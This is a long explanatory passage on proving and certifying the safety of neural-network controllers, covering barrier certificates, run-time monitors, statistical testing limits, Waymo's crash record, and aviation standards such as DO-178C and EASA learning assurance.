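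Some properties follow from a network's form, regardless of its training data. One is monotonicity, such as the requirement that a nearer obstacle never leads to weaker braking. One input could be the nearness n = 100 − d, where d is the distance in metres. If no weight between n and the output is negative, increasing n never lowers a value in the next layer. ReLU preserves this order, so the same holds for every later layer and for the braking force. A training program can enforce the restriction by storing each of these weights as a square, w = s², and adjusting s, so the network satisfies the property without a verifier.

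The restriction also rules out some useful functions. With these weights and ordinary ReLUs, braking can rise more and more steeply as the obstacle gets nearer, but it can never rise and then level off, the way real braking does at the limit of the tyres' grip. Designers can solve this by adding units that output the smaller of two values.

A Lipschitz bound limits how fast the output can change:

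|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the straight-line distance between two inputs. If training prevents every layer from increasing distances, then L = 1 for the whole network. Suppose such a network gives "train" a score 0.5 higher than any other answer. Changing the image by a distance of less than 0.25 lowers that score by less than 0.25 and raises any other by less than 0.25, so the answer stays the same. This proves local robustness with one subtraction, whereas branch and bound might take minutes.

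The result can still be weak. A distance of 0.25 spread evenly over 10,000 pixels allows a change of only 0.0025 per pixel, which is less than one brightness step in a typical image file. A stronger result requires a larger lead, but a network that cannot increase distances can produce one only if the images of different classes are already far apart. The restriction may therefore reduce accuracy, as certified training does.

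### Extracting a decision tree

Engineers can also train a network to control a vehicle and then replace it with a simpler decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no tests. They record the network's actions in many situations and fit the tree to the record. The tree copies the network imperfectly, so it leads the vehicle into situations missing from the record. The engineers therefore run the tree, calculate what the network would have done in those new situations, and fit the tree again.

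Ignoring reaction time, a car travelling at 14 metres per second needs to brake at 98/d metres per second squared to stop within d metres. If a network has learned this formula exactly, a tree with three outcomes could replace the network for distances from 14 to 98 metres.

| Distance to obstacle | Tree brakes at | Network brakes at |
|---|---|---|
| 49 to 98 metres | 2 | 1 to 2 |
| 28 to 49 metres | 3.5 | 2 to 3.5 |
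| 14 to 28 metres | 7 | 3.5 to 7 |

The tree always uses the strongest braking that any distance in the range requires, so three comparisons prove that it never brakes too weakly. However, it can brake up to twice as hard as necessary. Keeping the excess below 10% would take 21 outcomes, and a tree that also handled different speeds would need many more.

The proof applies only to the tree, so the tree must control the car in place of the network, even if it performs worse. The method also depends on inputs that people can interpret, because a tree that tests the brightness of individual pixels is no easier to relate to a pedestrian than the network was.

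### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

A certificate is a function of the system's state that reduces a claim about the whole future to a claim about a single step. A barrier certificate shows that a system never reaches an unsafe state. If the system moves from state x to state x′ in one step, the certificate is a function h for which

- h(x) ≥ 0 in every starting state
- h(x) < 0 in every unsafe state
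- whenever h(x) ≥ 0, h(x′) ≥ 0 as well.

The value of h starts at zero or above and no step can make it negative, so the system stays safe.

Suppose a network controls the flow of water into a tank 10 metres deep. Each minute a tenth of the water drains away, and the network adds u metres, where u lies between 0 and 2. The new level is

x′ = 0.9x + u.

To show that the tank never overflows, take h(x) = 10 − x. The third condition then requires u ≤ 10 − 0.9x. Since u is at most 2, this holds whenever the water is below 8.89 metres. A verifier therefore needs to check the network only at levels between 8.89 and 10 metres.

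A Lyapunov function, such as the one in the drone benchmark, is a certificate that the system converges on a target. It is zero at the target, and everywhere else it is positive and falls at every step. For a target level of 5 metres, one candidate is V(x) = |x − 5|. At 6 metres, the network must then add less than 0.6 metres of water, and at 5.01 metres it must add between 0.481 and 0.501 metres. Proving convergence therefore requires checking the network at every level, and the margin for error is smallest near the target.

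In more complicated systems, a suitable h is hard to guess, so researchers train a second network to represent it. Training checks the conditions only at sampled states, so a verifier must then prove them for all states, using the controller, the equations of motion and the certificate network together. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) derives a condition that holds exactly when a ReLU network is a valid barrier certificate, so its algorithm can reject invalid certificates as well as prove valid ones. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) uses linear bounds, as CROWN does for ordinary networks.

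The number of state variables limits these methods. The tank has one, while a satellite's rotation has six (three for orientation and three for how fast it turns). Dividing each of the six into 100 intervals produces a trillion cells. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* reports improvements over earlier methods, particularly for systems with many variables. In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) nevertheless consider formal verification of neural networks impractical for complex spacecraft control, because it works only for small state spaces and short periods.

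A certificate also depends on the equations of motion being correct. If leaves block the tank's drain, the level becomes x + u, and a network that satisfied every condition can still flood the room.

### Letting a simpler controller take over

Run-time assurance checks the system while it operates, so nobody has to prove in advance that all of the network's commands are safe. *GURU* (2026) traces the basic pattern to the Simplex architecture, which Sha described in 2001. The learned controller normally operates the system, but a monitor transfers control to a simple, verified controller when the system nears the edge of its safe region. As *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* points out, this fallback controller doesn't have to do the same job as the learned one; in a car, it may only have to stop the vehicle.

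With the reaction time and dry-road braking of the earlier example, the stopping distance at speed v is

D(v) = v/2 + v²/14,

which is 21 metres at 14 metres per second. A monitor that waited until the obstacle was 21 metres away could be too late, because the car keeps moving between checks. Suppose the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, and the car can accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared. By the next check, it may have travelled 0.1v + 0.015 metres and gained 0.3 metres per second. The monitor must therefore apply the brakes if

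d < 0.1v + 0.015 + D(v + 0.3).

At 14 metres per second, the right-hand side is 1.4 + 0.015 + 21.76, or about 23.2 metres. If the obstacle is farther away than this, the car can start braking at the next check and still stop in time, whatever the network commands before then. Repeating the argument at each check proves that the car never hits a stationary obstacle.

The proof relies on the braking rate, the delay, the maximum acceleration and the distance to the obstacle, but not on any facts about the network. On the icy road from the earlier example, the threshold at the same speed would be 59.7 metres.

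Hobbs and colleagues distinguish switching to a fallback controller from filtering, in which the monitor changes a command only as much as safety requires. At 22.5 metres, the switching monitor would apply the brakes. A filter could let the car hold its speed until the next check, or accelerate at up to 0.39 metres per second squared, because the car could still stop afterwards. Filters often use a control barrier function, a version of h for systems whose controller is not fixed in advance. From every state where this function is zero or above, at least one permitted command must keep it zero or above. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Reorientation with Pointing Keep-Out Constraint* (Yang and Ben-Larbi, 2026) reports simulations of a spacecraft that had to avoid pointing in a forbidden direction. Rewarding the network for avoiding that direction didn't guarantee that it would,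 but adding a filter did.

### Tests in flight and in orbit

In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a filter on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter. The filter needs a model of the aircraft's motion, a function that becomes negative when the aircraft breaks a limit, and a backup manoeuvre, such as returning to level flight. It simulates the manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state. That state counts as safe if the manoeuvre would stay within every limit and end in a small region already known to be safe. Far from the limits, the pilot's commands pass through unchanged. Closer to a limit, the filter mixes them with the backup manoeuvre, which can take over completely.

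In September 2024, the aircraft flew 14 test scenarios over five flights. The filter enforced limits on acceleration, altitude and location, even when the pilot tried to break them. The commands came from a person rather than a network, but the mathematical argument is the same for any source.

Such a filter is harder to build when engineers don't know exactly how the aircraft will respond, and test flights are often meant to find that out. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) instead uses conformal prediction to calibrate pilot warnings on simulated flights. The monitor does not have to simulate the aircraft's motion during the flight, but the reliability of its warnings depends on how closely the earlier simulations resemble the real aircraft.

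Learned controllers have also reached orbit. *LeLaR* (2025) claims the first successful in-orbit test of an AI-based controller for a satellite's orientation. Hobbs and colleagues tested another network on a small satellite, where it had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. Before that test, they ran thousands of basic simulations, ten tests on the flight processor and eight with the orientation control hardware. The processor tests revealed an error in how the software calculated commands.

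In the orbital test, the sensor always pointed far enough away from the Sun. After about 1,250 seconds, however, the Sun had moved close to the target direction, and the network turned the sensor more than 30 degrees away from the target to avoid the Sun. Hobbs and colleagues also applied a monitor called BetterNet to the flight data. Like the TaxiNet guard, it uses the network's internal values, in this case to predict whether the network will meet its requirements. Its prediction began to fall at about 900 seconds, well before the network missed the target. This is encouraging, but it comes from a single scenario that resembled the simulations used to build the monitor. Hobbs and colleagues leave a full account of their safety filters to future work, so the paper does not show how well an automatic intervention performed.

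The X-62 has flown with AI controllers too. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a T-38 jet over eight flights, using live data from an infrared sensor. In a parallel programme in April 2026, the US Air Force tested rules that prevent AI controllers from exceeding operating limits. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* announced these tests but gave no results. According to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026), test pilots on board can disengage the AI. The pilot is therefore the final fallback, and no proof shows that the pilot will notice the danger and respond in time.

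*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested run-time assurance for cars in simulation by introducing random faults into high-level commands, such as which lane to use. Keeping the car physically safe was not enough to keep it on its mission, since a car can avoid every collision while following a command into the wrong lane. The framework therefore also checks commands against the mission, which engineers must describe in a form the monitor can use.

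### When the monitor depends on the camera

The braking condition uses the distance d to the obstacle, and in many cars that distance would come from a perception network. Suppose the network overestimates every distance by 50%. The monitor applies the brakes when the estimated distance falls to 23.2 metres, but the pedestrian is then 15.4 metres away. The car travels 7 metres before the brakes act and hits the pedestrian at 8.8 metres per second, or about 32 km/h. If the network fails to detect the pedestrian, the monitor never applies the brakes.

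If the network never overstates the distance by more than e metres, engineers can correct the condition by adding e to the threshold. But to find e, they have to know how wrong the network can be on untested images, which requires the model of the network they were trying to avoid. No value of e can account for a pedestrian the network doesn't detect. The F-16 tests largely avoided this problem because instruments can measure altitude and acceleration directly, and the satellite test avoided it by leaving perception out.

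The network's own confidence is also an unreliable warning. *GURU* cites evidence that uncertainty estimates get worse under distribution shift, when an independent check is most needed. A second copy of the same network would repeat the first one's mistakes. *GURU* notes that in nuclear power, the main concern about common-cause failures is a software fault that every identical copy shares, and the established defence is to use different designs. A car could follow this principle by measuring distance with radar as well as a camera, and braking if either detects an obstacle.

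The monitor's designers then don't need a full model of the perception network, but they must still measure how often the two sensors fail together. If each sensor misses one obstacle in a thousand, and heavy rain makes the radar miss a tenth of the obstacles the camera misses, both will miss one in 10,000, rather than the one in a million expected if their failures were independent.

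## Statistical evidence and operating records in place of a model

Engineers have to count how often a camera and a radar miss the same obstacle, because they have no other way to find out. Counting might also show whether the whole car is safe, and then nobody would need a model of its network. People already trust many things because they have performed well in tests. Passengers board aircraft although nobody can predict a pilot's decisions from the connections in her brain, and doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

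Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) apply this reasoning to AI in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*. They argue that developers must test a network on random samples to measure how well it handles new inputs, as trials measure the efficacy of medicines. This requires a description of the application precise enough for an independent engineer to draw random cases from it, a minimum performance derived from the risks, and a test on cases drawn after training. A fixed set of test images is unsuitable because knowledge of it would influence the training.

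For the train detector, somebody would have to specify how to pick random moments at random crossings. People could then label the photographs taken at those moments, so nobody would have to define a train in pixels.

### How long a failure-free test must be

Suppose that failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is

e^(−λT),

which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. After T hours without a failure, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 3/T.

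| Target failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | With one unit | With 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| One in a million hours | 3 million | 342 years | 4 months |
| One in 100 million hours (Sifakis's figure) | 300 million | 34,000 years | 34 years |
| One in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

The last target comes from civil aviation, where it applies to catastrophic failures. It is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that meets the target still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

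Their paper and another from the same year, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, are the classic sources of this argument. Butler and Finelli considered a system with an allowed failure probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. Both papers concern conventional software, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on the code, so it applies equally to a neural network.

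Developers who repair each fault they find and extrapolate the improvement still need long periods of testing, because testers find the frequent faults first and each later repair improves the program less. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on a program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini report a similar pattern in a command and control system, where the estimated time to the next failure less than quadrupled between the 40th and 130th failures, while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold.

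Systems that act rarely are an exception. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's calculation gives a test lasting 1.3 years. Ashmore (2014) also argues, in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. A network that steers an aircraft or a car handles many inputs per second, so it doesn't qualify for this exception.

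### What else supports trust in pilots and medicines

If a pilot has flown 1,500 hours without an accident, then by the same arithmetic her record alone shows only that she has fewer than one accident every 500 hours. No airline would accept that rate, so an airline's confidence in her must come mostly from other evidence.

Much of the evidence that a pilot will fly safely comes from other pilots. She has the same kind of eyes, reflexes and common sense as thousands of people who have flown safely for decades. Examiners know how people fail, for example through fatigue, alcohol or panic, and can set tests and rules accordingly. A second pilot can catch many of her mistakes, and her bad habits endanger only the aircraft she flies.

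Little of this carries over to a network. A licensing test samples a person's skills, and examiners rely on long experience of how those skills go together. With networks, as Nessler and colleagues warn, an input that fails may lie among three or four that work. Nor can developers borrow much confidence from earlier networks. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded n times out of n. Someone who starts with no opinion about the method should give the next attempt a success probability of

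(n + 1)/(n + 2),

so after ten successes there is still a one in twelve chance of failure. Even this assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and they know of no convincing measure of similarity for software. Finally, every car in a fleet may run the same network, so a fault in it endangers all of them at once.

Medicines are a better comparison. A trial draws patients from a defined population, and a control group shows what would have happened without the drug. Developers can test a frozen network in much the same way. But medical trials aren't designed to establish rates of one in a billion. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be one in 1,000. Doctors can accept this when the benefit to the patient is large enough, and they continue to report side effects after approval. The drug also stays the same molecule, whereas developers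 replace their networks, and the streets where those networks operate change over time.

Trust in ordinary machines often relies on continuity. A bridge that holds a 40-tonne lorry will hold a 20-tonne one, so engineers can test it under more stress than it will meet in use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually lacks this property. Neural networks may lack it too, since Sifakis's driving agents sometimes failed in a scene once it had fewer obstacles.

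### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian statistics can combine such background knowledge with test results. The assessor states how probable each failure rate seemed before the test, then adjusts those probabilities based on the results. Littlewood and Strigini show that a short test contributes little. An assessor who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours, but will test it for only 1,000, must essentially believe from the start that it will run that long.

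Few assessors can defend a complete set of prior probabilities. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure probability is below this value", and assumes the worst about everything the statement leaves open. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to networks that stay fixed in use.

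For example, suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a conventional program contains no faults, and it then handles n inputs correctly. In the worst case, the remaining 10% all falls on a failure probability of about 1/n, which is low enough for the program to plausibly pass the test but high enough to matter in later use. The expected failure probability after the test is therefore at most about 0.04/n. After 1,000 correct answers, that is one in 25,000, compared with about one in 1,000 for an assessor who initially considered every failure probability equally likely.

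This starting point is hard to defend for a network. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, note that failures of learned models are so easy to find that no one can expect perfection. A more realistic assessor might be 90% confident that the failure probability is at most one in 10,000. After 1,000 correct answers, her worst-case expected failure probability is about one in 7,200. Further successes cannot bring it below one in 10,000, because her statement allows the failure probability to be exactly that.

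Zhao and colleagues propose to base the initial confidence on how developers built and checked the network, with formal proofs of robustness as part of the evidence. The published theorems also assume that inputs are independent and that neither the mix of inputs nor the network changes. Zhao and colleagues list justifying or relaxing these assumptions among the open problems.

### Certifying a network by sampling

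*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that regulators certify networks without seeing their weights. An authority sets an acceptable failure probability δ and a range of disturbances ε, such as glare or sensor noise. The developer then samples the network's behaviour with two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA.

RoMA takes an image that the network classifies correctly and makes many randomly disturbed copies. For each copy, it records the network's highest score for a wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, either directly or after rescaling, RoMA uses that distribution to calculate how often a wrong answer would score above a chosen threshold. gRoMA averages the results over randomly chosen images of one class and uses Hoeffding's inequality to add a margin for sampling error.

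The certificate bounds how often random disturbances cause errors on images that the network otherwise gets right. It doesn't cover pedestrians whom the network misses in the undisturbed image, deliberate attacks, or conditions outside ε.

RoMA relies on the normal curve to estimate the probability of failures that never occurred in the sample, and this reliance is also its main weakness. A probability of one in a billion corresponds to a score six standard deviations above the average. A sample of 1,000 scores seldom includes one even four standard deviations above, so it can't show whether the curve has the right shape at six. Levy and Perl cite a comparison in which RoMA estimated a robustness of 94.44% when exhaustive counting gave 94.61%. The difference is small enough for most purposes, but it is more than a million times as large as one in a billion.

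Hoeffding's inequality avoids the normal curve but needs enormous samples. For a margin m and a confidence of 99%, the number of images is

n = ln(100)/(2m²).

If m is one in a billion, this is 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take 73,000 years at a million images per second. A simple test in which no errors occurred would need 4.6 billion images.

Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with an emergency braking system that is allowed to fail once in a billion hours. They divide this allowance among glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, according to how often each occurs. But the tools give a probability of error per disturbed image, and converting that to an hourly rate requires knowing how errors in successive frames depend on one another. The example uses no measurements from a braking system, and they describe it as a proof of concept. The more useful part of their proposal is the first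 step, which requires an authority to state publicly how many failures it will accept.

### New software and new conditions

A certificate of this kind lapses when the developer materially changes the system or its domain of use. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even a repair has this effect, because a bad repair can introduce a new fault of any severity. The only direct evidence that a repair has not done so is another long run without failure. Engineers can see which lines changed in conventional software, but retraining can alter every weight in a network. A network retrained to perform better at night may therefore make new errors in daylight.

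A change in conditions can do the same without any change to the network, as TaxiNet's results for bright and dark images showed. A failure rate measured on a railway line with little fog depends on the weather there as well as on the train detector. The rate may be far too low for a foggier line, and longer testing on the first line would not correct it.

### The driverless-car record

Driverless taxis are the largest practical test of trusting a system without a verifiable model. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US urban areas by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those expected of average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

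| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The counts and intervals in the table are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals assume that the human rates are exact, so the true uncertainty is larger. Even so, chance cannot plausibly explain the gap between the Waymo and human rates.

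The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers, and seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. The reduction in front-to-rear injury crashes was smaller, at 48%. Waymo's cars had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with an expected 13, a difference that could be due to chance.

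Waymo's researchers published the method in a peer-reviewed journal, and their latest paper there covers 56.7 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises this work, along with a study of insurance claims that also found substantial reductions. Such studies are possible only for operators that publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares the mix of crash types, so that it can include every company that reports crashes to the US road safety regulator. Its results are consistent with the earlier studies, but they don't include crash rates.

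Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. Waymo acknowledges several weaknesses in its comparison with human drivers. The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, because nobody knows how far sober, attentive ones drive. They also don't account for the time of day. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported injury crashes, using a national estimate of 32% that may be wrong for the cities where it operates. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The human rate for serious injuries has no such adjustment, which probably makes human drivers look better than they are.

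The human benchmark also depends on which streets are counted, and Waymo puts it at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo weights these benchmarks by where its cars drive, so they can change between editions. The San Francisco benchmark for serious injuries was 0.44 per million miles in Waymo's figures to March 2026 and 0.39 three months later. These changes are far too small to reverse the result.

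### What the crash record can resolve

Minor crashes are difficult to compare because driverless operators must report any contact that causes damage, while many human drivers report nothing. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile per hour. Estimates of driverless incident rates also depend on what researchers count. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) gives an average of 1.67 incidents per million miles from late 2020 to late 2024, whereas *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives 9.4 for 2024.

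Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison between autonomous and human driving. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), human driving in the US causes about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet drove 271 million miles without a death, that would show with 95% confidence only that its death rate was below 1.1 per 100 million miles. Waymo's table combines deaths with serious injuries, so the 95% reduction does not measure the change in deaths alone.

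Software updates make it harder to show safety from operating records. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts 648 Waymo crashes between June 2025 and April 2026, spread over three software versions. The fleet drove about 557,000 miles a day in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, it would take 26 days without a serious crash to show that a new version has a lower rate of serious crashes than human drivers. Showing the same for deaths would take 13 to 16 months without one, and Waymo would probably have replaced the version by then.

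Waymo's record therefore shows that people can have good grounds to trust a learned system without a verifiable model. It supports trust in the average performance of whole vehicles, for moderate and severe injuries, in the places where they have driven. This was feasible because human drivers crash often enough for a statistical comparison. If the cars average 20 miles per hour, the human benchmark is one serious crash in about 240,000 hours, and the aviation target is some 4,000 times stricter. At the same speed, Waymo's entire record is less than 14 million hours.

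The record also came after the decision to let the cars drive. Waymo describes it as retrospective and says that it judges each software release beforehand through a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence. The five areas have no appreciable snowfall, so Waymo would need other grounds for its first driverless trips in snow.

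## What certification authorities ask for

Civil aviation authorities have to approve an aircraft's software before it carries passengers, whereas Waymo's crash record could grow only once its cars were on the road. The authorities cannot measure the very low failure rates they want, so they mostly accept evidence about how the software was written and checked. The standard for this evidence is DO-178C, which an international committee of industry and regulators published in 2011.

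Developers first work out the worst effect a software failure could have. This effect determines the software's design assurance level (DAL), which determines how much evidence the authority expects.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | What the tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | One in a billion | Every condition, shown to affect the result by itself |
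| B | Hazardous | One in 10 million | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | One in 100,000 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No fixed limit | Nothing specified |

The failure rates come from separate rules for large aeroplanes and cover all causes. DO-178C doesn't convert them into a rate for the software.

### From a requirement to a line of code

Take a horn that must sound when an aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. That is a high-level requirement. Engineers refine it into a low-level one, which names the variables and how often the program checks them, and a programmer writes

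if height < 500 and gear = up, then horn = on.

At levels A to C, reviewers check that every line of code implements a low-level requirement and that each low-level requirement follows from a high-level one. Other engineers write tests from the requirements, without looking at the code, and link each test to the requirement it checks. *Military Aerospace's What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* adds that engineers must show how the software behaves with invalid inputs and degraded sensor data.

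Structural coverage then measures which parts of the code these tests have run. Suppose the program also contains a line left over from the factory:

if mode = 7, then horn = off.

No requirement mentions mode 7, so no test sets it and the line never runs. The coverage report shows this, and the developers must find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the line should be removed. At level A, they must also show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Three tests are enough for the horn: low with the gear up (horn), high with the gear up (no horn), and low with the gear down (no horn).

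### Where a network breaks the chain

When a neural network finds the runway in a camera image, engineers can still write the high-level requirement and trace the program that runs the network. "Multiply by the table of weights, add the biases, replace negative values by zero" is a precise low-level requirement, and a few lines of code implement it. But the same code would run any other network of that shape, including one that cannot find a runway. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, and engineers have no requirements for individual weights. The slides *SAE International and EUROCAE's ARP6983 / ED-324 (2025)*, from two bodies that write aviation standards, place the traceability gap at the low-level design, because the machine develops that design and engineers cannot trace it directly to functional needs.

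Coverage also fails to show whether a neural network has been tested thoroughly. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage.

Researchers have tried counting neurons instead of statements. In a strict version, the tests must make every ReLU active at least once and inactive at least once. The two-pixel contrast network, which should compute |a − b|, shows how little this guarantees. Suppose that training had produced

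f(a, b) = max(0, 2a − 2b − 1) + max(0, 2b − 2a − 1).

The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give the correct answer, 1. Each ReLU is active for one input and inactive for the other, so these two tests achieve full coverage. But the input (0.5, 0) gives 0 instead of 0.5, and the network misses every edge with a contrast of 0.5 or less.

Full statement coverage doesn't prove that conventional code is correct either, but it helps reveal code that no requirement calls for, which a person can then read. The faulty contrast network has no extra part to find. If a neuron in a larger network stayed inactive throughout the tests, no requirement or comment would explain its purpose.

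In a paper for a conference of civil aviation directors in September, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) accepts that a learned system's behaviour may be "difficult to describe fully through flow-down of requirements". Flow-down is the path from the high-level requirement to the line of code.

### Learning assurance and the W

EASA's substitute, called learning assurance, relies on evidence about the data and training instead of the code. In early guidance quoted by Aviation Today (2021), the agency identified the main challenge as guaranteeing that training on sampled data leads to adequate performance on unseen data. Developers must show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the component meets its requirements and is sufficiently general and robust.

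Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. Requirements and design run down the left side to the code, and tests run up the right side, each opposite the requirement it checks. *EASA and Daedalean's CoDANN II (2021)*, a joint report with a company that develops vision systems for aircraft, turns the V into a W:

1. Allocate requirements to the learned component.
2. Collect and manage the data.
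3. Plan the learning process and train the model.
4. Verify the learning process.
5. Implement the trained model for use on the aircraft.
6. Verify that implementation and integrate it.
7. Check the data and the learning independently, and verify the component against its requirements.

Training is at the bottom of the first V and implementation is at the bottom of the second. EASA's concept papers, which guide early applicants, break these steps down into numbered objectives. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise the objectives that matter most for a network.

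| Objective | What developers must show |
|---|---|
| DM-07, DM-08 | The data meet stated requirements for completeness, accuracy and correct labels |
| LM-02, LM-05 | The model reaches chosen performance figures on independent data |
| LM-03 | They have identified the training tools, and qualified them if they want credit for the training process |
| LM-04 | Numerical bounds on how well the model generalises |
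| LM-06 | Converting the model for the aircraft has not degraded its behaviour |

LM-06 addresses the mismatch between verified and deployed networks that TorchLean is meant to remove. The others need more explanation.

### Operating domain and data

In learning assurance, the operational design domain determines which inputs the requirements cover. For a runway detector, developers might declare ranges for time of day, cloud, rain, approach angle and age of the runway markings, and then show that the data represent these conditions.

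The number of combinations makes this hard. With ten such parameters and five bands for each, there are 5¹⁰ combinations, or about 9.8 million. A set of 100,000 images leaves at least 98.9% of the combinations without an example. Developers therefore have to argue that the missing combinations resemble the ones they photographed, which is an assumption about how the network behaves between its examples.

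According to Christensen and colleagues, the concept paper also requires verification against a formal specification and evidence that the model stays stable across the whole domain, including under rare combinations of conditions. The table of advisories serves as the formal specification for their collision avoidance networks, but a runway detector has no such table.

### Generalisation bounds

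A generalisation bound limits how much worse a network may perform in use than on the examples its developers have. The simplest kind counts the networks that training could have produced. If there are H of them and n training examples, then with 99% confidence, the error rate in use exceeds the rate on the training data by at most

√((ln H + ln 100)/(2n)).

An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters. At 32 bits each, they allow 2⁴¹⁶'⁰⁰⁰ different networks, so ln H is about 288,000. With a million training examples, the bound is 0.38, so a network with no errors in training could still be wrong 38% of the time in use. For a perception network with 60 million parameters, the same formula gives more than 25, which is uninformative because no error rate exceeds 1. More refined bounds are tighter, but network size remains an obstacle.

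Testing on new examples avoids the problem because the network was fixed before anyone drew them. With 10,000 fresh images, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 1.5 percentage points at 99% confidence, whatever the network's size. Both calculations assume that the examples are independent and come from the conditions of use. The margin also applies only to the average error over those conditions, so a network can meet the bound and still fail on nearly every image taken at dusk.

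Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the usual evidence for LM-04 as a mixture of extensive testing and theoretical analysis, meant to show that the model will not fail on new inputs. A bound on an average error rate can support only the weaker claim that failures are no more frequent than a stated rate.

### Robustness and explainability

To demonstrate robustness, developers must show how the network responds to small disturbances, such as noise, and to adverse or abnormal situations. Verifiers can prove robustness to small disturbances near chosen inputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA and others are exploring formal methods for networks, run-time monitors and automatically generated tests as acceptable ways to meet the objectives. A proof from α,β-CROWN could therefore count as evidence, but developers do not have to supply one.

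EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how an application produces its results. Pilots need this information at the right moment to decide whether to follow the application's advice. Developers and auditors need more technical information to find faults and justify the network's behaviour. Suggested methods include extracting rules from the network and using heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most affected the answer.

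A heatmap might show that a network's output depended on the runway edge rather than on a cloud. This helps engineers find faults, but they can't use the heatmap as a system model because it has no variables for distance or angle and no bound on its error. In its guidance, EASA expects developers to add other safety measures, such as a monitor, when they can't gain full insight into the model's logic. The explainability objective therefore doesn't require them to produce an abstract model of the network.

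### How far the rules have got

None of this is binding law yet. EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. According to EASA, the notice proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace reported that the proposal would prepare the industry for AI that assists people (Level 1) or works in a team with them (Level 2). It also reported that a second proposal in 2026 would extend the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA was still moving towards those area-specific requirements in September 2026.

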